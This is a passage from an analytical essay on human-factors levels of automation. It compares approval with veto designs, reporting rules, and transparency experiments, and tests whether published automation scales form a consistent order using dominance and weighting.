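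Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*. The pilots strongly preferred consent, mostly because it left them in control, but leaned towards exception when time pressure or workload was high or the task was less critical. Exception makes sense for less critical tasks because a missed veto does less harm. It also gets the work done under high workload, but that is when people are least likely to finish a check before the time to veto runs out.

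### Experiments comparing approval with veto

Heath Ruff and colleagues ran two experiments in which one person supervised several simulated unmanned aircraft. In the first, published in 2002, consent led to better performance and *situation awareness* than manual control or exception. Situation awareness is how well a person perceives, understands and can project the state of the system. Later authors disagree about the result of the second experiment, from 2004. Cummings and Mitchell report no difference between the levels, while Reynolds reports higher workload and poorer performance under exception.

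Reynolds compared the two arrangements by having 24 students work under both. The students supervised a simulated aircraft that photographed ground vehicles, while software that was 80% reliable marked the vehicles it classified as threats. Under consent, the student had to accept or reject each image. Under exception, the software processed each image after 15 seconds unless the student acted first, and the student could restart the 15 seconds with a hold button.

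| Average result | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Images judged correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time to process an image | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Workload rating | 37.8 | 38.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but the length of the window is a more interesting explanation. Fifteen seconds is about four times the average processing time. If the times were exponentially distributed, about 98% of reviews would finish within that window, and students could use the hold button for the rest. Most answers seem to have come before the deadline, so the students were working much as they would at level 5. We can learn little from the experiment about a window of three or four seconds, which would also count as level 6.

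Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto under heavier load. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft sent to destroy targets. Three people used each of four designs, which were roughly at levels 1, 2, 4 and 6. In the level 6 design, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Everyone completed one session with seven unexpected events and another with 13.

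Occasionally a chat message removed a target from the orders, and the operator had to make sure no aircraft fired on it. Across all four designs, operators destroyed one wrong target in the easier session and seven in the harder one. People at level 6 made more of these mistakes than people at levels 2 and 4, which Cummings and Mitchell interpret as complacency. They suggest that management by exception may be unsuitable where a mistaken action would have serious consequences, as with weapons, and more suitable for reconnaissance.

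Their advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The difference between designs was not statistically significant, and complacency about automatic firing can't explain why people at level 1, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more mistakes than those at levels 2 and 4. The experiment also had no level 5 design. Cummings and Mitchell treat their level 4 design as the closest to consent, but it only recommended changes to the schedule, and the operator still armed and fired the weapons.

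*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews a later series of experiments by Gloria Calhoun and colleagues, also on unmanned aircraft. In one, people took longer to plan routes when automation was high because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid. In another, people at the higher level checked too little and missed a routing error that came after a run of reliable suggestions. Both experiments varied how many steps the computer performed, so they don't isolate the change from approval to veto.

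Another experiment in the series let people choose between levels while they analysed images. Ruff and Calhoun report that the choice correlated very strongly with extraversion. Highly extraverted people chose the level at which they had to respond only if they wanted to veto the computer, while less extraverted people chose the one that required their consent. If people pick their own level, comparing results at the two levels therefore also partly compares more extraverted people with less extraverted people.

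## Levels 7 to 10: what the computer tells the human

At levels 7, 8 and 9, the computer selects an action and carries it out without asking for approval or allowing time for a veto. In the storm example, the software picks route W and sends it straight to the autopilot. The aircraft turns at the same moment at all three levels, which differ only in the rule for informing the pilot.

| Level | What makes the software report the new route | How the pilot finds out |
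|---|---|---|
| 7 | Any change of route | By reading the report |
| 8 | A question from the pilot | By thinking to ask |
| 9 | The software's own judgement that the pilot should know | By reading the report, if there is one, or by noticing the turn |

Level 8 gives the pilot the extra task of asking the computer about the job. Johnson and colleagues draw this request as a human function but mark it as optional, because the computer can finish the job whether or not anyone asks.

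People can ask only about things they know or suspect, so being able to question a system doesn't help a pilot who has never heard of it. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it contributed to two fatal crashes. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers meant MCAS to be invisible to pilots.

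The definition of level 9 doesn't specify how the software decides what to tell the pilot. A program that reports any change adding more than two minutes to the flight is at level 9, and so is one that reports only a change of destination. The two-minute rule could easily produce more reports than a pilot at level 8 would ask for.

### What level 10 adds

In the original table, the computer at level 10 keeps the reporting rule from level 9 and also decides whether the job should be done at all. At level 9, somebody has already decided that the aircraft should go round the storm, and the software chooses the route and flies it. At level 10, the software might keep the old route because it predicts that the storm will fade. This step is easy to rank because everything at level 9 stays the same and the computer makes one more decision.

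At level 10, the condensed list instead has a computer that "decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human". Ignoring someone could mean refusing their instructions, telling them nothing, or both. A system that locked the pilot's controls but announced every action would ignore the pilot's instructions while keeping the pilot as well informed as at level 7. The condensed list has no clear place for such a system. If level 10 means that the computer never reports, moving up from level 9 gives the computer more authority but removes one of its tasks, reporting to the human.

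### Two ways to count a report

In the original table, informing the human is the computer's job. If "more automated" means that the computer does more of the work, a computer that always reports is therefore more automated than one that seldom does. The list ranks them in the opposite order, which makes sense only if "more automated" means that the human has lost more.

Suppose the software makes 100 route changes across an airline's flights. At level 7, it reports all 100. At level 8, it reports only the 30 that pilots ask about, and at level 9, only the 10 it selects. Ranking the levels by how much work the computer does puts level 7 highest and level 9 lowest. Ranking them by how much information the pilots lose reverses the order, because the pilots miss nothing at level 7, 70 changes at level 8 and 90 at level 9.

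Ranking the levels by who decides what to report, instead of by the number of messages, doesn't preserve the list's order either. At level 7, the software reports everything, so nobody makes that decision. At level 8, the pilot makes it by asking or not asking, and at level 9, the computer decides whether each change is worth mentioning. Moving from level 7 to level 8 therefore gives the human a decision, while moving from level 8 to level 9 hands it to the computer.

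Johnson and colleagues ask whether starting an action or telling the human about it is more valuable. They answer that it probably depends on how critical the action is and how important the message is. For example, if a computer switches on a fan and reports a fire, the report is more valuable.

Fewer reports can also leave people better informed. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI systems, reports that teams often prefer explanations triggered by a concrete need, such as low confidence or a high-risk action, to continuous ones. That is close to the rule at level 9. A pilot who skims 100 messages may miss an important one that they would probably notice among ten well-chosen ones. But this works only if the software can identify what matters, and it can't report faults it doesn't detect.

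### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for a Royal Society meeting, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) blamed accidents in automated systems on poor *feedback*, which is what the computer tells the human about what it has done or is doing. He disagreed with the many people who blamed too much automation.

In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it could no longer do so. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, an autopilot compensated, without alerting the crew, for a fuel leak that had left one wing lighter than the other. The crew found the leak only because the second officer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge.

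Norman imagines the captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated either way. But a first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have looked for the reason.

To show that the same failure can happen without automation, Norman describes a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979. The captain became incapacitated while landing, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer called out that the aircraft was too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered, so the silence didn't seem unusual. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

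The Cape Cod crash shows that this kind of failure can happen without automation, but it doesn't rule out the autopilot as a cause in the other two cases. A pilot flying the 747 by hand would have felt the growing need to hold the wheel over. The autopilot removed that information, and its designers didn't replace it. Norman partly accepts this, writing that automation does cause many of the problems, but only because people design and apply it badly. The Cape Cod crash also weakens the comparison with a talkative first officer, because it shows that a human colleague can be as silent as a machine.

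In a sense, the autopilots did report what they were doing, because they turned the same control wheel that the pilots used, and anyone who looked could have seen it move. Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again missed the wheel's position, despite having read the report of the original incident. A computer can therefore follow the rule at level 7 and always inform the human, yet leave the human unaware of what it is doing. Announcing every small correction wouldn't help, because the crew needed to know that the corrections were growing.

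To give that warning, an autopilot has to track its own corrections and recognise an unusual pattern. Norman thought that any competent programmer could arrange this for one known fault, but that nobody in 1989 knew how to do it for faults in general. He concluded that the automation of the time had too little power, not too much. The warning also raises the direction problem in practice, because an autopilot that warned the crew would do everything the silent one did and more, which makes it more automated if the scale measures the machine's work but less automated if it measures the human's loss of information.

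The silent autopilot and the one that warns the crew would have the same authority over the aircraft, so feedback can vary while the division of the task stays fixed. This is possible at any level. At level 5, for instance, Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback for some of the bad actions that pilots approved. The condensed list mentions informing the human only at levels 7 to 9, although a level 4 system can also explain its suggestion well or badly.

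Norman summarizes the paper with a different emphasis in a later essay about self-driving cars. He recalls arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors grow complacent. Better feedback may not solve this problem, because a complacent supervisor may not read it.

### Experiments that change only the information

Researchers who test this idea usually call it *transparency*, a confusing word because it could also describe a system that nobody notices. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe distinguish *seeing into* the automation from *seeing through* it. For seeing into it they prefer "apparency", a term they credit to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report. The experiments below are about seeing into automation.

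*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components. The more transparent design showed automatic activity beside each component and added spoken and visual messages about that activity. Crews with this design responded faster when something went wrong, noticed more deviations and found the task less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

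In the third experiment, an automatic system carried out whole procedures while crews watched and stepped in when it was interrupted. Extra displays of the system's past and current activities did not improve situation awareness, workload or the crews' success in reaching their goals. Crews with these displays noticed fewer deviations and checked less of the plant's information.

In the third experiment the computer did most of the work, but the information was also on separate screens, whereas much of it had been next to the components before. Crews may have watched the new screens instead of the plant, so the result doesn't establish that feedback stops helping with this kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson recommend caution about extending the benefits to it, and the evidence seems to support no stronger conclusion.

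Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, describe two similar experiments, also with licensed nuclear operators. The first found no clear benefit from explicit feedback and pointed to changes the display needed. The second found a clear benefit. These may well be the same experiments as Skraaning and Jamieson's first two, so they shouldn't count as additional evidence. But they suggest that how a display presents feedback matters as much as whether it presents any.

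*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a wider review of 17 studies. Transparency looked promising when people responded to a computer's proposals, or supervised the computer and could intervene. The results were less convincing in the six studies where people only monitored the automation. Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload. Most participants were not experts in the work they simulated, and some samples were small.

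The weaker results for monitoring are relevant to levels 7 to 9, where the computer acts before it reports. Information can improve people's understanding without improving their performance if they can't act on it. One monitoring study did find better situation awareness, in people watching a robotic member of a military squad.

#### Separating information from advice

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of experiments in which people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The better vehicle depends on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 142 students 120 missions each. The computer recommended a vehicle on half the missions and was right 82.5% of the time.

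The researchers varied the information separately. One group got no extra information, another saw bar charts of the computer's final scores for each vehicle, and a third saw charts that also showed how the computer had calculated those scores. On the condensed list, adding a recommendation moves the design roughly from level 2 to level 4, but adding charts doesn't change the level.

Students chose correctly on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. The charts raised accuracy significantly only when there was also a recommendation, but a direct test found no significant difference between their effects with and without one (p = 0.28). The results therefore do not establish that information helps only alongside advice.

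| Extra information | Average time for a correct decision |
|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds |
| Final scores | 19.9 seconds |
| Final scores and how the computer calculated them | 15.7 seconds |

Students who saw the most information were faster than those who saw a moderate amount, so more feedback doesn't always slow people down. The content of the feedback also matters. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency helped people use a computer's advice accurately, but information about the computer's confidence did not.

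Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that extra information without a recommendation might count as a low degree of automation, since the computer has analysed the data for the person. If it does, adding the charts changes the degree of automation as well as the feedback.

#### Information on request

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of task to compare information that was always displayed with information that people could request. This resembles the difference between levels 7 and 8, although the human still chose the vehicle. The researchers tested 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another, with a computer that gave the right advice 80% of the time.

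Students requested the extra information on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it appeared without delay. They asked more often about missions they had rated as difficult, but not about those where a mistake would cost them more money. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never asked. For someone who never asks, level 8 is in practice the same as a system that never reports.

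People were no more accurate when they asked for the information than when they always had it or didn't have it. The researchers also pooled six of their experiments to compare more information with less. More information led to faster decisions, lower workload and better use of the advice overall. People used the advice better because they accepted good advice more often. They did not become reliably better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the computer.

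### Losing information as a loss of control

A defender of the list can reply that levels 7 to 9 show how much the human can still control, and were never meant to measure how much work the computer does. A person who doesn't know what the computer has done can't correct it. For example, a pilot who learns that the aircraft has turned onto route W can turn it back.

This reply works if the levels rank what the human *can* find out. At level 7, the pilot gets a report of every action; at level 8, the pilot can get a report of any action by asking; and at level 9, the pilot can't count on getting any report. A pilot at level 8 who asks about every action learns at least as much as one at level 9, and a pilot at level 7 learns about every action without asking. That order doesn't depend on how many questions the pilot asks or how many reports the software sends without being asked. But the pilot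 must know that the system exists and be able to ask a general question, such as what it has done since take-off.

The reply fails if the levels rank what people actually find out. A pilot who never asks learns nothing from the computer at level 8 but might learn a good deal at level 9. The experiments also give limited support to the idea that people turn information into control. Loft's group found no reliable improvement in catching the computer's mistakes, which is the part of control that matters most here. In the third experiment, the nuclear crews with extra displays noticed fewer deviations.

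How much control a report gives the human also depends on the action. The pilot can reverse a change of route, though this uses some fuel. If the computer has fired a weapon or permanently deleted a file, the human has no control over that action at level 7, 8 or 9, and a report can help only with what the computer does next.

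## Which levels can be ranked against each other

Besides objecting to the order of the reporting levels, Johnson and colleagues argue that the levels as a whole are "neither ordinal nor representative of value". If they are right, a higher number doesn't mean that there is more automation or that the computer has taken over something more important.

Johnson and colleagues argue against the order mostly by raising doubts. They suggest that whoever filters the options may have more power than the person choosing, and that a report may matter more than the start of an action. They also distinguish two senses of "autonomy". *Self-sufficiency* is how much a machine can do without outside help, so a robot vacuum cleaner that does a whole room unaided is highly self-sufficient. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside control, which a Mars rover lacks if engineers on Earth control it tightly.

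Johnson and colleagues argue that a level 6 machine is fully self-sufficient, since it can do all the work on the task, but not at all self-directed, since it works only on a human's initiative and under a human's direction. On their account, it isn't half autonomous, even though 6 is near the middle of the list. By the same reasoning, levels 5 to 10 tie on self-sufficiency, because at each of them the computer can find the options, select one and carry it out.

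Johnson and colleagues conclude that several task-specific dimensions describe autonomy better than a single scale does. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that the ten levels have no order. Things that differ in several ways can still form a chain, as three of the four job offers did.

Braun, Flad and Hohmann take the opposite view in *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*. They assess 14 published descriptions of levels, including Sheridan and Verplank's. One of their criteria is that the order of the levels must be consistent with increasing automation, and all 14 meet it. They don't explain how they checked this, but dominance is one way to do so.

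### Testing the condensed list

To compare levels by dominance, we must place each one on every dimension. The condensed list has three dimensions: which options the computer offers, who starts the action, and what the computer tells the human. The codes below rise from 0 to 3 as the human loses control. They are illustrative and don't come from a published scale, and they show only the order within each column.

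| Code | Options the computer offers | Who starts the action | When the computer tells the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The human | Always |
| 1 | The full set | The computer, if the human approves | If asked |
| 2 | A few | The computer, unless the human vetoes | If it decides to |
| 3 | One | The computer alone | Never |

At level 5, the computer offers one option and carries it out if the human approves. If we assume it also reports what it did, the codes are (3, 1, 0). The other levels are coded the same way.

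| Level | Options | Start | Telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each level after the first raises one code and lowers none. The options code rises to its maximum first, then the start code, then the telling code. Every level therefore dominates all the levels below it, and the ten form a chain. We don't have to decide whether the start code matters more than the telling code, because moving up a level never raises one and lowers the other. Under this coding, the ten levels are ordinal, and Johnson and colleagues' claim is too strong.

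Several of the coding choices favor the list. Below level 7, the condensed list doesn't mention telling the human anything, so the zeros there are assumptions. The 3 at level 10 assumes that "ignoring the human" means never reporting. Counting a full set of options as a loss of control is also debatable, because it rests on the computer determining what the full set contains. If a full set didn't count, levels 1 and 2 would tie, which would barely affect the order. A more serious problem is that the options column still works only if every offer is binding or none is.

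*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* sets designers the goal of combining high automation with high human control. It would therefore reject the premise that "more automated" means the human has less control, because that definition makes the goal impossible.

The result also depends on the direction in which we score the telling column. Suppose we count a report as work the computer does, so that "always" scores 3 and "never" scores 0, and leave the other two columns unchanged. Level 7 becomes (3, 3, 3) and level 10 becomes (3, 3, 0), so the order of levels 7 to 10 reverses. Levels 8, 9 and 10 also can no longer be ranked against levels 1 to 6, if we still assume that the computer always reports at those lower levels. For example, a level 8 computer starts actions by itself, which a level 6 computer doesn't, but it reports less.

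That makes 18 incomparable pairs out of 45. If the computer gets no credit for reporting at levels 1 to 4, on the grounds that it has no action of its own to report there, the number falls to six, but levels 7 to 10 still rank in reverse order.

### Designs that are not on the list

Three columns with four codes each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, ten of which are in the condensed list. Getting from (0, 0, 0) to (3, 3, 3) one step at a time takes nine steps, three in each column. These steps can be ordered in 9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680 ways, each giving a different chain of ten designs. The condensed list is one of these chains.

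Levels in the middle of the list cannot be ranked against most of the 64 combinations. Level 5, for example, is coded (3, 1, 0). A combination is equal to or below it if its codes are no higher than 3, 1 and 0 respectively, which allows 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 combinations. A combination is equal to or above it if its codes are no lower, which allows 1 × 3 × 4 = 12. Level 5 itself is in both groups, so 19 combinations are comparable with it and the other 45 are not. Levels 4, 6 and 7 are also each incomparable with 45 combinations. Only levels 1 and 10 are comparable with all 64.

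Some of these combinations make little practical sense. If the computer offers no option, it has nothing to start. If the human starts the action, the computer has no action of its own to report. A computer that displays several routes and immediately flies one of them only appears to offer a choice. Removing these combinations reduces the number of chains from 1,680 to 155 and leaves 32 combinations, 14 of which are still incomparable with level 5.

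One of the 155 surviving chains matches the condensed list except at levels 3, 4 and 5. The two lists compare as follows in the storm example.

| Level | Condensed list | Alternative list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The computer shows a few routes; the pilot starts the turn (2, 0, 0) | The computer shows every route and flies the one the pilot approves (1, 1, 0) |
| 4 | The computer shows one route; the pilot starts the turn (3, 0, 0) | The computer shows a few routes and flies the one the pilot approves (2, 1, 0) |
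| 5 | The computer shows one route and flies it if the pilot approves (3, 1, 0) | The computer shows a few routes and flies the top one unless the pilot objects in time (2, 2, 0) |

In every row, the alternative leaves the pilot more routes to choose from but less control over the start, so the two designs can't be ranked against each other. Each list is still perfectly ordered within itself. If one laboratory used the condensed list and another used the alternative, each could correctly say that its own level 5 was more automated than its own level 4, but they couldn't say whose level 5 was more automated.

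Two incomparable designs can still both be ranked against a third. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses dominance to order autonomous systems by the quality of their attributes rather than their degree of automation. It arranges the systems in a *lattice*, a structure in which any two members have a lowest member above them both and a highest member below them both. The lowest design above the two level 5 designs is level 6, at (3, 2, 0), so both are less automated than level 6.

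Johnson and colleagues' variation, which combines the veto of level 6 with the reporting of level 8, is (3, 2, 1). It dominates level 6 and is dominated by level 8, but it can't be ranked against level 7. It gives the human a veto that level 7 lacks, while a system at level 7 reports every action without being asked.

#### Systems in current use

Current AI systems also gain ability and authority separately. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) surveys AI that helps run computer services. A program that can only read data about a fault becomes more capable when it starts choosing its own diagnostic queries, but it still has no authority to change anything. Compared with a simple script that restarts a crashed server without asking anyone, this program does more of the diagnosis but has less power to act, so neither ranks higher on both.

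The survey places systems on two independent axes. It defines its five levels by authority alone, according to the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. This gives the levels a clear order, but a reader who knows only a system's level doesn't know how much of the diagnosis the computer does.

*Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) also shortens the scale. Its five levels for AI agents in cars run from no support, through a suggestion or preselection, action after approval, and action unless vetoed, to action by the system. They keep the order of the condensed list but leave out whether the system tells the person what it does, which avoids the argument about which way that column should run. But a car that announces everything it does and one that does the same things silently are then both at the top level.

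Systems with several parts can also be hard to rank, even if every part fits the condensed list, because the parts may work at different levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers software in which people and computers explore data together, usually through charts. It found only five of the ten levels in use, the highest being level 7, and one system that worked at different levels in different modules.

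Suppose one program prepares the data at level 2 and draws the charts at level 7, and another does both at level 4. The first is less automated in preparing data but more automated in drawing charts, so the programs are incomparable. Two modules with ten levels each give 100 possible programs and 4,950 pairs. Dominance leaves 2,025 of those pairs (41%) unranked, even though the levels within each module are fully ordered.

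### Testing Endsley and Kaber's levels

Mica Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes ten levels and puts approval and veto at different numbers from the condensed list. Endsley and Kaber wanted the levels to suit manufacturing, teleoperation, air traffic control and flying, where people have several goals, several tasks competing for their attention and little time.

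They built the levels from four functions, which *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) defines as follows:

- *Monitoring*: scanning displays to see the state of the system.
- *Generating*: working out options or strategies for reaching the goals.
- *Selecting*: deciding on one of them.
- *Implementing*: carrying it out.

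At each level, each of the four functions belongs to the human, the computer or both. For the test, we can code these as 0 for the human, 1 for both and 2 for the computer. This coding is again only an illustration, but its direction is easier to defend because all four functions are work on the task. There is no column like telling, which could reasonably be coded in either direction.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing | Codes |
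|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer | 1, 0, 0, 2 |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer | 1, 1, 0, 2 |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
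| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer | 1, 2, 0, 2 |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Dominance ranks 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order as the published numbers. The other three pairs are incomparable:

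- *Levels 3 and 4*. At level 4, the computer helps to generate options, which it doesn't do at level 3. But the human takes back part of the implementing.
- *Levels 6 and 7*. At level 7, the computer generates all the options, but the human takes back all of the selecting.
- *Levels 7 and 8*. At level 8, the computer does all the selecting, but the human helps to generate options again.

There had to be at least one pair of levels that can't be ranked against each other. Each of the four functions can rise by at most two steps, so a chain of designs, each ranked above the last, has at most eight steps and nine designs, which is too few to include all ten levels.

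Levels 3 and 4 can go in either order. Level 7 can go below level 6, between levels 6 and 8, or above level 8. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 orders that fit the functions equally well, including the published numbering. Braun and colleagues conclude that these levels are consistently ordered, but they need a further reason to prefer the published numbering to the other five orders.

Any two of the six orders agree on at least 42 of the 45 pairs. Leaving out level 7 and either level 3 or level 4 gives eight levels that can all be ranked against each other. But the functions don't determine whether level 7 ranks above or below level 8.

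The same three pairs are incomparable whatever number between 0 and 2 is used to score "both". But the test assumes that "both" means the same division of work wherever it appears, which is doubtful. Monitoring is shared at every level from 2 to 9, so a level 5 system that did most of the monitoring would get the same monitoring score as a level 6 system that did very little, even though those two systems would also be incomparable.

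### Using weights to settle the order

A weighted score can rank the three remaining pairs. We multiply each function's code by a weight that reflects its importance, then add the results. The table below gives every function a weight of 1, except in the last two columns, where generating gets a larger weight.

| Level | Equal weights | Generating weighs 1.5 | Generating weighs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
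| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 12 |

With equal weights, level 3 ties with level 4 and level 6 ties with level 7. A weight of 1.5 for generating reproduces the published order, but a weight of 3 moves level 7 above level 8.

Level 4 scores higher than level 3 if generating is weighted more heavily than implementing. Level 7 scores higher than level 6 if generating is weighted more heavily than selecting, and higher than level 8 if generating has more than twice the weight of selecting. Suitable weights can produce any of the six orders. No set of positive weights can change the order of the other 42 pairs, because dominance already determines it.

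People could reasonably choose different weights. Someone who thinks that whoever filters the options holds the power has good reason to give generating a weight of 3. A safety engineer whose machine could crush someone's hand might care most about implementing, which would put level 3 above level 4. The human and the computer do exactly the same things whichever weights are chosen, so observing the machine more closely won't show which weights are right.

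Some published measures use explicit weights. Braun and colleagues describe one from 1998, by Wei and others, that weights each task by its complexity, criticality and difficulty. The level of automation is the total weight of the automated tasks divided by the total weight of all tasks. Anyone who disputes a score can at least see which weight they disagree with.

Braun and colleagues' own measure is based on the options that the automation leaves to the human. For each thing under control, such as a car's speed, they quantify the range of options a person has with the automation and divide it by the range under manual control. They subtract the result from 1, so the score is 0 if the automation leaves the person's options unchanged and 1 if it leaves none. For a whole system, they average these scores with equal weight.

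A plain average is also a choice of weights. A car that steers itself completely but leaves speed to the driver scores 0.5, as does a car that removes half of the driver's options in both steering and speed. Neither car dominates the other, and they tie only because the formula weights steering and speed equally.

The paper's worked example avoids this problem. It compares three driver-assistance systems as a car approaches a stationary car from 150 metres away. Each system resists the accelerator and then brakes. System B pushes back on the pedal twice as hard as system A. System C pushes as hard as B but begins 30 metres earlier. Averaged over the whole approach, the scores are 0.56 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.64 for C.

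As Braun and colleagues describe the systems, each seems to restrict the driver at least as much as the one before it at every distance, so ranking them by dominance would give the same order without any averaging. A system that pushed back more strongly than C but began later would be harder to rank, because its place would depend on how much weight each metre of the approach was given.

### How big a step is

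Each level number on the condensed list is the sum of the level's three codes plus 1, so the codes have equal weight. Level 5, for example, is 3 + 1 + 0 + 1. Twelve of the 64 combinations have the same total, including the alternative level 5 with its few routes and its veto. Treating the numbers as quantities therefore means treating a shorter list of options, the loss of approval and the loss of a report as equally large changes.

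Even within one column, the steps are unequal. With ten routes round the storm, the computer hides none at level 2, seven at level 3 and nine at level 4. The size of the step from level 5 to level 6 depends on the veto window. Under the same assumptions as before, if reviews take 40 seconds on average, a 10-second window lets 78% of actions start before the operator has finished checking them, while a 120-second window lets only 5% through. The list also has no rule for how many hidden routes are equivalent to one unchecked action.

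One design change can also affect several things at once. Johnson and colleagues imagine a computer that gets the options and immediately selects one, without waiting for the human to ask for a selection. They accept that this might raise the level of autonomy, but ask whether it is better. The human can no longer control when the computer selects and no longer sees the options.

We can compare the steps between levels in a common unit if we measure their consequences. In the storm example, suppose the pilot judges the weather perfectly but can choose only from the options the computer offers. The flight then loses 5 minutes at level 2, 9 at level 3 and 19 at level 4, so the step from level 2 to level 3 adds 4 minutes and the step from level 3 to level 4 adds 10.

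If the computer's forecast had been right, route W would have been the best of the ten, and neither step would have added any delay. We can compare steps on a particular flight by minutes of delay, but delay measures the effect of the automation in that day's weather, not the amount of automation. Johnson and colleagues' claim about value is better supported than their claim about order, because the same step up the list can add ten minutes to one flight and nothing to the next.

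## Attempts to keep a single ranking

A single ranking is useful to researchers because it lets them look for rules about what happens as automation increases. One such rule, from NASA slides, is that a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and causes more trouble when it fails. Another, from Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Both rules depend on what "more automation" means.

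In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an exchange about levels of automation, which David Kaber opened with an article on the assumptions behind them. According to a summary in the electronics magazine EE World, Kaber took up several existing criticisms, including the complaint that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber still wanted to keep the levels but describe them in more detail. Kaber (2019) explains in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* that designers would get an account of how people perform at each level, how hard they work and how well they understand the situation, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. Some of the specialists who replied to the 2018 article suggested ways to repair the levels, and others recommended giving them up.

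### Naming one attribute

One way to keep a single ranking is to define the levels by one attribute. The NASA slides define the level as how much of the human's mental and physical work the automation replaces. Other possible attributes are how much control the human keeps and how much work the machine does. If the attribute is a single quantity, as weight is, it puts all designs in order.

Automation creates work as well as replacing it, which complicates ranking designs by the work they replace. Suppose a job takes a pilot ten minutes by hand. Design A takes over six of those minutes and adds one minute of monitoring. Design B takes over eight and adds five. B replaces more of the pilot's work, but the pilot works for seven minutes with B and only five with A. Someone ranking the designs has to choose between counting the minutes replaced and counting the minutes the pilot still works.

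The balance can also change during a flight. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that automated systems seem to reduce pilots' workload during much of normal flight but may add to it in demanding situations, such as a late change of runway. A highly automated airliner is sometimes harder to fly in an abnormal situation than an older one. The ranking of two aircraft could therefore reverse between a quiet flight and an emergency.

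People who rank systems by different attributes also get different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, lists three bases for ranking their autonomy: how well the agent performs tasks, the agent's role and the user's role. On the scale of agents' roles, the AI is a consultant at level 2, where it helps when a person calls on it. On the scale of users' roles, the *user* is the consultant at level 3, where the agent takes the initiative in planning and doing the work, whereas level 3 on the scale of agents' roles is an equal collaboration.

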